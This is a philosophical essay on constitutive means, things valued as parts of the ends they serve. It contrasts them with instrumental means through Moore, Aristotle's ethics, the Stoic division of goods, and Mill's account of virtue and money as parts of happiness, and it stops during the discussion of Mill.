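# Constitutive means: things valued as parts of the ends they serve

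## Causing an end and making it up

A constitutive means serves an end by making up part or all of it. Philosophers contrast it with an instrumental means, which serves an end by helping to cause it. A painkiller is an instrumental means to relief because it acts on the body and later stops the headache. On many people's understanding of friendship, honesty is a constitutive means to it, because telling a friend the truth is part of being friends rather than a step that brings about a friendship later.

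People take painkillers for the sake of relief and tell the truth for the sake of a friendship. The word "means" can describe both, although a painkiller causes relief and honesty is part of friendship. The difference matters because moral philosophers, like anyone else trying to find out what people value, tend to begin by separating the things people want for their own sake from the things they want only for the sake of something else. Painkillers are easy to sort this way, but honesty is harder to sort for someone who cares about her friendships.

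### Ends and what serves them

An *end* is whatever someone pursues or wants to be the case, whether or not they ought to. Schmidtz's *Choosing Ends* (2008) likewise uses the word for the things people do pursue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), writers use the word both for actions, such as lighting a room, and for states of affairs, such as the room's being lit. The choice affects what counts as part of the end. A morning run is part of the activity of exercising, but only a cause of the state of being fit.

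A *final end* is an end that someone pursues for its own sake, whether or not it also serves something else. The usual way to look for one is to keep asking "why?". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that they have what they need, and that is good perhaps because it brings them pleasure. If someone then asks why pleasure is good, and the only answer left is "it just is", they have reached something good in its own right. The example concerns what is good rather than what people pursue, but the same method of questioning applies to both.

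An *instrumental means* is distinct from the end it serves and helps to cause it, as flicking a switch causes a room to be light. A *constitutive means* makes up part or all of the end it serves, as playing one measure of a sonata is part of playing the sonata. The encyclopedia's entry on instrumental rationality, which gives both examples, also counts as a means anything that meets a precondition for the end, such as registering for a conference in order to attend it. This report treats registration as an instrumental means because it isn't part of attending. If the organisers abolished it, people could attend exactly the same conference.

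Constitutive means come in two sorts. The first is a *component*, which is one ingredient of an end among others, as the third act is of a play. Nobody can have the whole end without it, so a company that leaves out the third act has put on a cut version. Friendship is looser than a play, and many friendships survive a few lies. Still, if honesty is a component of friendship, two people who deceive each other about everything important have, at best, a poor friendship.

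A *realization* is one specific way of achieving a general end. Someone wants entertainment this evening and goes to a concert. The concert is her entertainment for the evening; she doesn't sit through it and then receive the entertainment as a result. But she could have had an entertaining evening without it, since a film would have done. (If what she wanted was a cheerful mood at bedtime, the concert was a cause after all. Again, it depends on what the end is.)

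In *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, the philosopher David Wiggins (1980) describes a constituent as something whose existence counts as the "partial or total realization of the end", and contrasts it with a drug that relieves pain. Schmidtz distinguishes partial from total realization with an example about clothes. Putting on a suit is a way of being well-dressed, while putting on a tie is part of putting on a suit. The tie is a component of that outfit, but someone can be well-dressed without one, so whether something is a constituent depends on which end is in question.

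In *Means and Ends*, a short essay on Aristotle, Saint-Andre (2022) imagines someone who hears about the possibility of a loving, lifelong marriage and replies, "what's in it for me?" Saint-Andre calls this reply incoherent from an Aristotelian point of view, because such a marriage is part of a flourishing life and needs no further benefit to belong there. "Incoherent" seems too strong, since people do marry for money and know what they are doing. But the reply does wrongly assume that whatever contributes to a good life must do so by producing something else.

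### Telling a part from a cause

In clear cases like the painkiller, four features distinguish a means that causes its end from one that is part of it. An instrumental means is distinct from its end, comes before it, could be replaced by another means that works as well, and no longer matters once the person has what she wanted. Each of these features, used as a test, misclassifies some other cases.

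Distinctness is the deepest difference, and the philosopher G. E. Moore stated it most sharply in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore observed that a good thing may need both its causes and its parts in order to exist, but that it needs them in different ways. It needs a cause only because of the laws of nature. Under different laws, the very same good might have existed without that cause, and relief without the drug would be the same relief. It needs a part whatever the laws of nature are, because the good cannot even conceivably exist without it. If we remove the cause in thought, exactly the thing that had value remains, whereas removing the part leaves something else.

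People go wrong when they reverse the test and ask whether the *means* could exist without the end. Even a means that is part of its end can do that. Actors can perform a third act by itself, and a woman can be honest with strangers. Ylikoski's *Causal and constitutive explanation compared* makes the same general point about physical systems, whose parts can exist without the system, though the system cannot exist without parts. So the woman's honesty with strangers is no evidence that her honesty is merely a cause of her friendships.

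It is also unclear what "distinct" means. Wilson (2020), in *Classifying Dependencies*, looks for what separates causation from grounding, the broad relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. He finds no account of distinctness that doesn't already assume the difference he wants to explain. Overlap in space and time isn't a reliable test, because two events can occupy the same place at the same moment, as in the case he borrows from David Lewis of a conference and a goblin battle. The difficulty is a practical one in everyday cases, since a person deciding whether honesty is distinct from friendship has to consult her idea of what friendship is and can't settle the question by observing friends.

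Timing seems an unreliable way to tell whether something causes an end or partly makes it up. A tablet comes before the relief it causes, whereas constitution, as Ylikoski describes it, takes no time. A glass is fragile because of its molecular structure, and if the structure changes, the fragility changes at the same instant. But in Wilson's example, a building is a church today partly because somebody consecrated it, possibly centuries ago, which is a plausible view of what makes a church. Wilson also gives a converse case from mechanics, where the force on an object and its acceleration are simultaneous, although many would call the force a cause. He doesn't rest his argument on either case, because a determined opponent can reinterpret both. For human ends the church example is enough, since so many of them depend on the past. Two people can be old friends, for instance, only if they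 have been friends for a long time. *Diachronic causal constitutive relations* (2020), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that biologists and psychologists should drop the strict separation of causal from constitutive relations, which people often defend on grounds of timing.

A headache can usually be relieved in another way, such as with a different drug or a nap, but it seems nothing can stand in for honesty in a friendship. Realizations, unlike honesty, are constitutive means that can be replaced. Schmidtz considers a two-mile run that he takes to get some aerobic exercise, for which his stationary bicycle would serve as well. He could choose between them to spare his knees or let his neighbours sleep. Yet on the morning he takes the run, it *is* the exercise. Ylikoski finds the same thing in nature, where two objects can both be fragile because of quite different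 structures. Moore's test, which works well for components, also fails for realizations. Exercise is conceivable without this run, so applying the test mechanically would wrongly class the run as a causal means, like the painkiller.

The rule also fails in the other direction. If only one drug cures a disease, there is no other way to cure it, but the drug still causes the cure and is not part of it.

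Whether a means can be dropped once the end is achieved doesn't reliably show whether it is a cause of the end or a part of it. In some cases it does. Someone whose headache has gone can forget about the tablets, while a person who has made a good friend can't decide that honesty is no longer needed. But the first measure of a sonata is part of the performance even though it is over within seconds. And some causes must last as long as their effects. Wiggins gives a cloak, alongside the pain-relieving drug, as a clear case of a causal means, yet a person in the cold has to keep the cloak on to stay warm.

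Wilson proposes looking at the principles by which one thing depends on the other. In the cases here, a fact about human physiology connects the tablet with relief, and a researcher could discover that connection or find that it doesn't hold. If honesty is a component of friendship, the two are connected by an understanding of what counts as a friendship. This approach also works for the concert and the run, since it takes no experiment to establish that a concert counts as entertainment or that running counts as exercise. Hard cases remain, because people disagree about what counts as a friendship, and some of them will think honesty merely helps friendships last.

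### Wanting a thing for itself and for something else

So far the question has been how one thing serves another. Whether a person values the first for its own sake is a separate question, and the two are easy to confuse.

We can value one thing both for its own sake and for the sake of something else. Schmidtz sorts ends into four kinds but insists that they overlap. For example, a man may run because he loves being out running and also because he wants to be healthy. Some philosophers go further and allow that a thing's usefulness can be the reason to value it for itself. According to the encyclopedia's entry on intrinsic value, Christine Korsgaard holds this view of things like beautifully enamelled frying pans. Their owners prize them as more than a way to fry eggs, but they might not if the pans were useless.

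So a person who would stop caring about something if it no longer served her other ends may still value it for itself. The philosopher Tenen, writing in *The Journal of Ethics*, accepts that valuing a thing for the sake of something else is conditional, lasting only while the thing contributes. But he doubts that valuing a thing for its own sake has to be unconditional, and points to family heirlooms. A family that treasures a grandfather's watch may lose interest on learning that it was never his, but it doesn't follow that they had been treasuring it as a tool.

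Something can also be part of an end I value without my valuing it for itself. Moore thought it was invalid to infer the second from the first, and compared the inference to arguing that because two stones are two in number, each stone must be two. A whole can be very good while one of its parts, considered alone, is worth nothing. A woman may love a play and find no merit in the messenger's speech in its second act, but still object if the director cut it, because then it would no longer be the play she loves.

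She doesn't want the speech for itself, but she doesn't regard it as a dispensable route to something else either, so neither of the usual labels fits her attitude. The entry on intrinsic value leaves room for this. It rejects the view, often implied in philosophers' writing, that a thing can borrow its value only by being a means to something good. A medical test result can be good news because it indicates health, though it does nothing to produce health. The entry suggests that the relation of part to whole might be another way for value to pass from one thing to another.

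### "I am honest because I want good friendships"

Suppose an interviewer asks a woman why she is honest, to find out what she values, and she gives that answer. Has she named a means or a value?

The word "because" doesn't show whether an action causes an end or is part of it. Philosophers of action often identify what someone is doing by asking her why she is doing it. In the stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, a cook is chopping nuts because she is making a salad. The chopping is part of making the salad, but the explanation sounds just like one that cites a result. Candace Vogler, whose theory the entry covers, counts both kinds of explanation as calculative reasons. On her account, a person has a calculative reason when what she does is either a step towards the point at which her action is complete or a part of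 its larger whole.

So two different women could give the interviewer the same answer. One has noticed that liars lose their friends. If she could tell a lie that nobody would ever detect, friendship would give her no reason to be honest. The other thinks the undetected lie would spoil something even if her friend stayed as warm as ever, because she sees telling each other the truth as part of a good friendship. Her answer leaves open whether she also values honesty where no friendship is at stake. An interviewer who crosses honesty off the list because it serves friendship treats both women like the first.

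## Aristotle and the Stoics on parts of happiness

Aristotle had no separate term for a constitutive means, but he distinguished such means from others in the fourth century BC, when he asked how virtue, wisdom, pleasure and wealth contribute to happiness. "Happiness" is the usual translation of his word *eudaimonia*, which doesn't name a feeling. He reports in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people take being happy to be the same as living well and acting well (1095a18–20). The numbers in brackets are Bekker numbers, which give the page, column and line in Immanuel Bekker's nineteenth-century edition of the Greek, so that readers can find a passage in any translation.

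Aristotle never set out the distinction in one place, so readers have to assemble it from short passages in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, the *Eudemian Ethics* and the *Politics*. Several of these passages are mainly about something else, such as why anyone should bother to become wise.

### Activities and products

The *Nicomachean Ethics* opens by dividing ends into two kinds (1094a3–6). Some are activities, and others are products distinct from the activities that produce them. Medicine aims at health, shipbuilding at a ship, military science at victory and household management at wealth. Aristotle thinks that such products are better than the activities. He gives no example in that chapter of an end that is simply an activity, but the flute-player he mentions later would fit. A flute-player's good lies in playing (1097b25–27), and he does not play for the sake of any further product.

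Skills also serve one another. Bridle-making comes under horsemanship, and horsemanship comes under military science, so people pursue the lower ends for the sake of the higher ones. Aristotle adds that it makes no difference to this ranking whether the ends are activities or products (1094a16–18). Bridle-making produces a bridle and is not part of riding, whereas a cavalryman's riding in a charge is part of the fighting. Aristotle describes both as "for the sake of" a higher end, without commenting on the difference.

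He is no more explicit a few chapters later, when he argues with Plato's followers about whether all good things share a single nature. There he distinguishes things good in themselves from things good for the sake of these, which tend to bring about what is good in itself, preserve it, or prevent its opposite (1096b10–13). These are all ways of causing something or keeping it going, and the list doesn't include parts. But he allows the two groups to overlap. People seek understanding, sight, certain pleasures and honours even on their own, and he would class these as good in themselves even if people also seek them for something else (1096b16–19).

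In *Nicomachean Ethics* I.7, Aristotle looks for the most complete end. We choose wealth and flutes only for the sake of other things, so they are not complete ends. We always choose happiness for itself and never for anything else. We choose honour, pleasure, intellect and every virtue both for themselves and for the sake of happiness (1097b1–5). We would choose each of them even if nothing good resulted, but we also suppose that through them we shall live happily.

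The test in that passage, whether we would still choose a thing that had no good effects, shows that honour and virtue are final ends, but not how they serve happiness. The word "through" doesn't show this either, because it can introduce either a cause or a part, like the "because" in "I am honest because I want good friendships". The Greek preposition it translates, *dia*, is equally flexible.

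Another argument in the chapter seems to favour the view that happiness has parts. Aristotle says that happiness is the thing most worth choosing and that we don't count it as one good among others. If we did, adding even the smallest good to it would make a better total (1097b16–20). If friendship were separate from happiness, a person with both would be better off than a person with happiness alone, and happiness would lack something, which Aristotle denies. If friendship is already part of happiness, nobody can add it. Modern readers disagree about whether he meant this, and the argument may only show that happiness is not on the same scale as other goods.

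### Things toward the end

The sentence that has most obscured constitutive means for English readers is in Book III, chapter 3 of Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*. W. D. Ross translates it as "We deliberate not about ends but about means" (1112b11–12). A doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal, nor an orator about whether to persuade, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They take the end as given and consider how to reach it.

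The Greek phrase translated as "means" is *ta pros to telos* (in this sentence the plural, *ta pros ta telē*). As Saint-Andre points out, it literally means "things toward the end". Here *pros* indicates only that one thing bears on another or has it in view. It doesn't imply that one causes the other or that the two are distinct.

Suppose a woman wants to give her friend a good birthday. She asks for the afternoon off, buys fish, cooks dinner, and makes a toast at the table. All of these are things toward the end. The afternoon off and the shopping are instrumental means, since they make the evening possible and are over before it starts. The dinner is a realization of the end, because giving him this dinner is her way of giving him a good birthday, though a day at the coast might have worked instead. The toast is a component of the dinner. English speakers would naturally call the shopping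 a means, but few would call the dinner a means to the birthday.

Ross's word "means" therefore narrows what Aristotle allows people to deliberate about. If we deliberate only about means in the ordinary sense, the woman can work out where to buy fish, but she can't deliberate about what a good birthday for this friend would be. Something other than reasoning would have to settle what her end amounts to. On the literal wording, she is still deliberating about things toward her end when she asks whether her friend would like or hate a party. Another English version of *The Nicomachean Ethics* narrows the phrase even more. At the close of the chapter, it makes choice a matter of "what brings about ends" (1113a), which excludes parts of ends.

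The literal translation leaves room for constitutive means but doesn't prove that Aristotle had them in mind when he wrote III.3. Healing and persuading look like results that a doctor or an orator brings about. Aristotle then says that if several things would produce the end, people ask which would do it most easily and best, and then work back to a first step that they can take themselves (1112b15–20). This describes planning a treatment well, but it is a poor description of deciding what a good birthday is. The statesman's case may be different, because a fair court helps to cause good order in a city but is plausibly also part of that order.

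In I.6 Aristotle remarks that a doctor attends to human health, or perhaps rather to the health of a particular person, since he treats people one at a time (1097a11–13). He is arguing against Plato that knowing some universal good would not help a doctor to cure anyone. But the goal of producing health is not always specific enough to act on. A doctor with a frail patient of ninety has to decide what being healthy would mean for her before he can choose a treatment. Aristotle doesn't say whether that decision counts as deliberation, and the dispute among his modern readers is largely about this kind of case.

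### As health produces health

In Book VI, chapter 12 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that something can produce happiness in a different way from how medicine produces health. He is answering a doubt about the use of two kinds of wisdom, *sophia* (theoretical wisdom) and *phronēsis* (practical wisdom, the virtue of someone who knows how to act well). Older translators render *phronēsis* as "prudence".

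*Reason in Action in Aristotle*, an article in the *Journal of the History of Philosophy*, sets out the doubt about whether wisdom is useful (1143b18–33). Theoretical wisdom doesn't study what makes people happy, so it seems useless for that purpose. Practical wisdom does study it, but we don't become better at acting justly merely by knowing which acts are just, any more than we become healthier by knowing the signs of health. Perhaps, then, practical wisdom tells us how to become good. But then people who are already good don't need it, and everyone else can take advice from a wise person, as patients follow a doctor's orders without studying medicine.

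According to the article, the doubt depends on an ambiguity that Aristotle often pointed out in words like "healthy". Some things are healthy because they show health, as a good complexion does, and others because they produce it, as exercise does. If practical wisdom is only knowledge of the signs of virtue, it is useless, and if it is only knowledge of the causes of virtue, one can rely on somebody else's.

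Aristotle first replies that both kinds of wisdom are worth choosing for themselves because they are virtues of the soul (1144a1–3). He then adds that they do produce something, though not as medicine produces health. Theoretical wisdom produces happiness "as health produces health", because it is a part of virtue as a whole and a person becomes happy by having and exercising it (1144a3–6).

Health produces health differently from the way medical treatment does. Treatment comes before recovery, and the patient can stop it once she is well. Health makes her healthy by being present in her. Her being healthy consists in things like her sound heart and easy breathing, and if she lost them she would no longer be well. On this account, wisdom likewise makes a life happy by being present and active in it. Nobody can borrow wisdom for this purpose, just as a patient can recover through a doctor's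 knowledge but can't be healthy through the doctor's health.

In this passage, however, Aristotle calls wisdom a part of *virtue*, not a part of happiness, and then says that having and exercising it makes a person happy. To conclude that wisdom is part of happiness, a reader has to add that happiness consists at least partly in exercising virtue. That is close to Aristotle's considered view, but he doesn't state it here.

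In the next lines, Aristotle returns to the phrase from III.3, saying that virtue of character makes the aim right and practical wisdom makes right the things toward it (1144a6–9). *Reason in Action in Aristotle* notes that "makes right" can be read in several ways, including finding the right action, settling on it and carrying it out well. How much practical wisdom has to do also depends on what the things toward the aim are. If they are only causes of it, a practically wise person has good aims and is skilled at getting results. If they include parts of it, she also has to work out what a generous or a just life would consist in for someone in her position.

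### What happiness consists in and what it needs

Aristotle separates the parts of happiness from its necessary conditions more carefully in *Eudemian Ethics* I.2 (1214b6–27) than anywhere in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that anyone who can live by their own decisions should set up some aim for living finely, such as honour, reputation, wealth or education, and look to it in everything they do. But first they must determine, without haste, which of our goods living well consists in and which things it is impossible without.

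Aristotle distinguishes being healthy from the conditions that health requires, and he applies the same distinction to living finely. Saint-Andre (2026), in *Eudemian Ethics I.2*, keeps the bare Greek expression for these conditions, "that without which". The phrase is useful because it covers anything a person can't do without, whether or not that thing is active in bringing the end about.

Aristotle then divides the necessary conditions into two groups. Some are common to practically everything. If we didn't breathe, or were never awake, or couldn't move, we would have nothing good or bad. Others belong more closely to a particular end, as eating meat and walking after dinner belong to good physical condition.

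People are unlikely to mistake breathing for happiness, because miserable people breathe as much as happy ones. The after-dinner walk is easier to mistake for a part of fitness, because it is tied to fitness in particular and fit people are often seen taking it. But like the morning run discussed earlier, the walk only helps to cause a fit body, although it would be part of an active life.

Aristotle thinks people quarrel about happiness because some mistake its necessary conditions for its parts (1214b24–27). Translators often write "constituents" here, but the Greek word is *merē*, the ordinary word for parts. He doesn't name the people he means, but wealth would illustrate the mistake. Someone might see that destitution can ruin a life and conclude that money is part of a good life. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he rejects wealth as the chief good because it is merely useful for getting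 something else (1096a5–7).

The chapter contains a warning against confusing the parts of living well with its causes, but no procedure for telling them apart. Asking whether anyone could live well without justice or without breathing won't distinguish them, because, as Moore observed, a good thing needs its causes as well as its parts. To tell them apart, a person has to answer Aristotle's other question, what living well consists in.

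Later in the same book he proposes to ask whether his two strongest candidates, virtue and wisdom, are constituents of the good life, "they or the actions arising from them" (1216a37–b2). The last phrase reflects a worry he also raises in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he notes that someone could possess virtue while asleep or suffering terribly, and nobody would call that person happy (1095b31–1096a2). So virtue as a settled state of character seems too inactive to make up happiness by itself. Virtuous activity is the better candidate, which fits his remark in VI.12 that wisdom makes people happy when they have it *and* exercise it.

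In the *Rhetoric* (I.5, 1360b) Aristotle lists parts of happiness, including good birth, friends, wealth, health, beauty, honour and virtue. The list is much broader than his ethical works would lead one to expect, and it includes exactly the kind of thing he tells readers to be careful about in the *Eudemian Ethics*. But the *Rhetoric* is a handbook for speakers, who have to start from what their audiences already believe, so the list is better evidence for the popular view of happiness than for Aristotle's own.

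In *Politics* VII.8 (1328a), Aristotle applies the same distinction to cities. The members of a community must have something in common, such as food or land, even if their shares are unequal. But a house and its builder have nothing in common in this way, though the builder's art is for the sake of the house. He concludes that a city needs property, but that property is not part of the city, which is a community of equals who aim at the best life possible.

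A house needs both a builder and bricks, but the builder can leave once the work is done, while the bricks remain part of the house as long as it exists. Aristotle doesn't use the example of bricks here, but it makes the contrast plainer. In his view, property is to the city as tools are to a house, because the community uses it to live well.

Aristotle adds that some property is alive, by which he means slaves as well as livestock. He thus uses the distinction between parts and conditions to exclude from the city people whose work kept it going. This exclusion follows only from his view of what a city is. Anyone who thinks that a city consists of everyone who lives and works in it can accept the point about builders and still count the slaves as members.

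The passage also raises a difficulty for his account of happiness. In the Greek, Aristotle says that whenever one thing is for the sake of another, the two have nothing in common except that one makes and the other receives. If that were always true, virtue could have nothing more in common with the happiness we choose it for, and constitutive means would be impossible. But in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that wisdom makes people happy by being possessed and exercised. The rule fits his examples in the *Politics*, builders and their tools, but he probably didn't intend it to cover the virtues.

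### The Stoic division of goods

The Stoics, a school that Zeno of Citium founded in Athens around 300 BC, put into one classification what Aristotle had left scattered. Their early books survive only in fragments and reports. Diogenes Laertius, in *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), a collection of philosophers' lives from about the third century AD, reports that they sorted goods into ends (*telika*, translated as "final" goods), means to ends (*poiētika*, "productive" goods), and things that are both (7.96–97). They sorted evils in the same way, and *Wisdom from the Early Stoics, Zeno of Citium 61* (2023), a blog post that reprints the passage, includes that list.

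| Kind | Goods | Evils |
|---|---|---|
| Final only | Confidence, high spirit, liberty, delight, gladness, freedom from pain, every virtuous act | Consternation, abasement, slavery, gloom, despair, excessive grief, every vicious act |
| Productive only | A friend and the advantages that come from him | An enemy and the harm he does |
| Both final and productive | The virtues | The vices |

Some of these entries make sense only given Stoic doctrine. The Stoics held that only the wise are free, so liberty and slavery here are conditions of character. "Freedom from pain" translates *alypia*, which means an untroubled mind. The Stoics did not count freedom from bodily pain as a good.

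Prudence, as one of the virtues, goes in the bottom row. The fifth-century anthologist Stobaeus preserves another version of the division, with examples involving prudence in all three classes. A prudent person, like a friend, is only a productive good, prudent walking is only a final good, and prudence itself, like the other virtues, is both. Aristotle's after-dinner walk was a condition of fitness, but the Stoic's walk belongs to happiness directly, because walking prudently is a way of acting well.

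### How a good can be both part and producer

In Diogenes Laertius' account, the virtues are means insofar as they cause happiness, and ends insofar as they complete it and so are part of it. This looks like a contradiction if a cause must be distinct from its effect, because courage could not then both produce a happy life and be part of it.

Cicero's dialogue *De Finibus* (45 BC; 1931 translation) gives a version that avoids the problem (3.55). His speaker, the Roman politician and Stoic Cato, gives moral action as his only example of a purely final good and a friend as his only example of a purely productive one. Wisdom is both final, because it is itself an activity of the appropriate kind, and productive, because it causes moral actions. So wisdom causes other parts of the whole it belongs to, and doesn't have to cause the whole itself.

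Outside Stoic ethics, too, a part of something can help bring about its other parts. In a string quartet, the first violinist's playing is part of the performance and also cues the other players. Honesty may be part of what a friendship consists in, and it may also cause trust, which is another part. The claims that honesty makes a friendship work and that honesty is part of it can therefore both be true.

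Diogenes' wording can be explained in a similar way. He reports that, for the Stoics, happiness consists in virtue, because virtue is the state of mind that tends to make the whole of life harmonious (7.89). A life has many elements, including work, friendships and troubles. Virtue is one of them, because it is a state of the person living that life, and it brings the others into harmony.

Cato also explains why actions should count as parts of the end and not as steps toward it. Wisdom, he says, is less like navigation or medicine than like acting or dancing, because its end is the exercise of the art itself (3.24). This matches Aristotle's division between activities and products, which also puts medicine on the side of products. Wisdom differs from dancing, Cato adds, in that every right action contains all the factors of virtue, while a single perfect movement doesn't contain all the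 movements that make up the art of dance. He concludes that a right action is right from the moment it begins, whether or not it succeeds (3.32). He makes the same point with the example of an archer, for whom doing everything he can to aim straight corresponds to the ultimate end, and hitting the target is something to choose but not to desire (3.22).

The 1931 translation of Cicero's *De Finibus* calls final goods "constituents" of the end, while an older English version says they "have reference to that end". The older phrase is as vague as "things toward the end", but here it must mean belonging to the end, which is a stronger relation than helping towards it. In the previous paragraph of the older version, health and wealth, which the Stoics called "preferred" things, "have no reference at all" to the end's nature. Cato explains their relation to the end by imagining that our goal is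 to throw a knuckle-bone, the ancient equivalent of a die, so that it stands upright. Landing upright helps, because the bone may then stay standing, but the landing is not part of the standing (3.54).

The Stoics therefore state several things that Aristotle leaves his readers to infer. They have separate names for goods that belong to the end and goods that produce it. They say explicitly that the virtues are parts of happiness, and that the same virtue can both be a part of happiness and produce it. Aristotle says in I.7 that we choose virtue for itself and for happiness, which is a claim about why we choose it. The Stoic claim is about how virtue contributes to happiness, and it would hold even for people who had never thought about why they choose to be virtuous. Aristotle does describe how wisdom contributes in VI.12, but he contrasts the way it produces happiness with the way medicine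 produces health, and doesn't ask whether wisdom might also work as a cause.

The Stoics could more easily be definite about the parts of happiness because they had a much narrower idea of it. They identified happiness with living virtuously and counted nothing as good except virtue and what partakes of it. Health, wealth and reputation are therefore not parts of happiness. Someone who thinks that health is part of a good life could use the Stoics' three classes but would have to put different things in them.

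Aristotle and the Stoics differ most clearly over friends. When Aristotle describes the self-sufficient good, he has in mind a person living alongside parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens, because human beings are social by nature (1097b8–11). The Stoics class friends as only productive goods, because a friend is another person and they think happiness is made up of one's own character, states and actions.

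Cicero has Cato deny that a Stoic cares about friends only for what they bring him. Cato says the Stoics do not adopt justice or friendship for their usefulness, since considerations of usefulness could then overthrow them, and that neither can exist unless people desire it for its own sake (3.70). This is consistent with calling a friend a productive good, because the friend and the friendship are different things. A man can help his friend toward happiness while each of them values the friendship for itself. So when a Stoic calls his friend a means, he does not imply that he would drop the friend for someone more useful.

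## Mill's parts of happiness and Moore's objection

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill agreed with the Stoics that virtue can be a part of happiness as well as a means to it, but he meant something different by happiness. The Stoics thought a happy life simply was a virtuous one, so virtue was an obvious part of it. Mill defines happiness in *Utilitarianism* (first published in 1861) as pleasure and the absence of pain, and it is much less obvious how a trait of character could be part of a pleasure.

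### Why Mill needs parts of happiness

Mill wants to show that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and that everything else is desirable only as a means to it. He thinks no one can strictly prove a claim about ultimate ends, and that the only evidence for such a claim is what people actually desire.

Miller (2019), in *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility*, divides Mill's argument into three steps: happiness is desirable as an end, the general happiness is desirable as an end, and nothing else is. Critics have attacked all three, but the parts of happiness enter only in the third. If people desire something other than happiness as an end, then by Mill's own test there is the same kind of evidence that it is desirable as there is for happiness.

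Mill admits that some people seem to want virtue just as truly as they want pleasure. He could have answered that they want it only for the happiness it brings, and Crisp (1997), in *The Proof and Sanctions of Utilitarianism*, finds it surprising at first that he doesn't. Mill avoided that answer because he thought people are happier, on the whole, when they love virtue for itself, even on occasions when it does none of its usual good. For example, others can't rely on someone who tells the truth only when it is useful.

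Mill holds that some people desire virtue for its own sake, and also that people desire only happiness for its own sake. Both claims can be true only if virtue has become part of those people's happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out the argument in numbered premises. It includes this qualification about parts in the premise that people desire only happiness for its own sake, which would otherwise be false by Mill's own admission.

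### How a means becomes a part

Mill gives music and health as examples of things that are parts of happiness from the start. People don't want music as a means to some further thing called happiness, because enjoying it is already part of their happiness. He describes happiness as a "concrete whole" with these things among its parts.

Other things begin as means to happiness and become parts of it through association. Crisp explains that, according to the psychological theory Mill grew up with, if two experiences often come together, having one tends to bring the other to mind. For example, a person who has always found fire hot will think of heat on seeing a fire. Similarly, a child learns that people treat her better when she is honest, and eventually the awareness of being honest pleases her by itself.

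Mill gives the example of money, which was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles. A man first wants money for what it will buy. Later he likes having it, and comes to want to have it more than he wants to spend it. This desire keeps growing even as he loses interest in the things he could buy. That is good evidence that he no longer wants money only as a means, since if he did, he would want less of it as he wanted to buy less. Power and fame differ slightly because some pleasure seems to belong to them naturally, but Mill thinks they too attract people mainly because they are so useful for getting other things people want.

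Mill generally approves of this process, since life would have few sources of happiness if people could enjoy only what satisfied their original desires. But the love of money, power or fame can make someone harmful to others, so he would tolerate it only up to a point, whereas he wants people to love virtue as strongly as possible.

Mill's parts of happiness therefore vary from person to person, unlike the ancient ones. The Stoics counted virtue as part of happiness for everybody, including people who cared nothing for it. On Mill's account, honesty may be part of one woman's happiness and only a means to her neighbour's, because the two have had different experiences. Psychologists have since run experiments on activities that merge with their goals in a similar way.

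Mill also ties a thing's being part of someone's happiness to her desiring it for itself. He says that people do not desire a thing for itself until it has become part of their happiness. If honesty is part of a woman's happiness in Mill's sense, she values it for its own sake, however useful it was to her at first.

### Moore's objection

Moore thought all this was nonsense. In "Hedonism", the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he starts from Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure. If money is part of happiness, then actual coins must be part of somebody's pleasant feelings. But the coins are in a box, not in that person's mind. Moore asks what things are distinct if coins and feelings are not, and adds that we may as well be told next that nobody can distinguish a cab-horse from St Paul's Cathedral.

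Moore also accuses Mill of covering up a contradiction. According to Moore, Mill says that money is desirable only as a means, then has to admit that people desire it for itself, and so pretends that a means to an end is the same thing as a part of it. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good as an end, depends on a strict separation between pleasure and the means to it, so Moore thinks Mill has destroyed a distinction that his own theory needs.

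This accusation is unfair, because Mill doesn't say that being a means to happiness is the same as being part of it. He says that money starts as a means and later becomes a part, which makes sense only if the two are different. He does say that music is both at once, but the Stoics had already explained that a thing can be both if it produces other parts of the whole it belongs to. Moore accepts something similar in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, where he argues that no part can cause the whole, because it would then have to cause itself, but that parts can cause one another.

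Moore's argument is stronger when he blames the confusion on the word "end", which can mean what people desire or what deserves to be desired. Money is an end for the miser in the first sense, but few people would call it one in the second. Mill thought the love of money often made people a danger to their neighbours, so he could hardly treat the miser's desire as good evidence that money is desirable in itself.

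The objection about the coins needs a separate answer. It also applies to virtue, because a trait of character, like a coin, is not a feeling.

### Having money and enjoying having it

One natural reply is that the miser's *having* the coins is part of his happiness, and that nobody ever thought the coins themselves were. Mill encourages this reading when he says that a person is made happy, or thinks he would be, by the "mere possession" of such a thing. Possessing a fortune, like being honest or having children, is a fact about someone's life. If happiness were a kind of life, possession could literally be part of it.

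But Mill says that happiness is pleasure, and possession is not a pleasure either. Suppose a miser loses all his money when his bank fails on Monday, but doesn't hear about it until Friday. Until then, he enjoys thinking about his fortune as much as ever. Conversely, a woman who inherits a fortune gets no pleasure from it until she learns that she has it. Crisp finds the same problem with virtue, because Mill allows that a person of settled good character may act well even when doing so is more painful than pleasant.

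Crisp tries several readings and concludes that only one lets Mill reach his conclusion. On this reading, people who desire virtue as part of happiness desire the enjoyable experience of being virtuous. Miller gives a similar account of the miser, who strictly speaking wants the pleasure of knowing that he has money. Mill offers some support for this reading when he says that people who desire virtue for its own sake do so because the consciousness of having it is a pleasure, or the consciousness of lacking it is a pain. If happiness consists of pleasures, then pleasures can certainly be parts of it.

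If Mill's miser wants a pleasure that his money gives him, then the money is an instrumental means to his happiness rather than a part of it. It is unusual in that it works without being spent, but it still works by causing the pleasure. Moore's test of imagining a thing removed gives the same result, because the miser's pleasure would continue if his bank collapsed, for as long as he didn't know about it. Mill's own phrase for these acquired objects of desire, "sources of pleasure", also suits causes better than parts.

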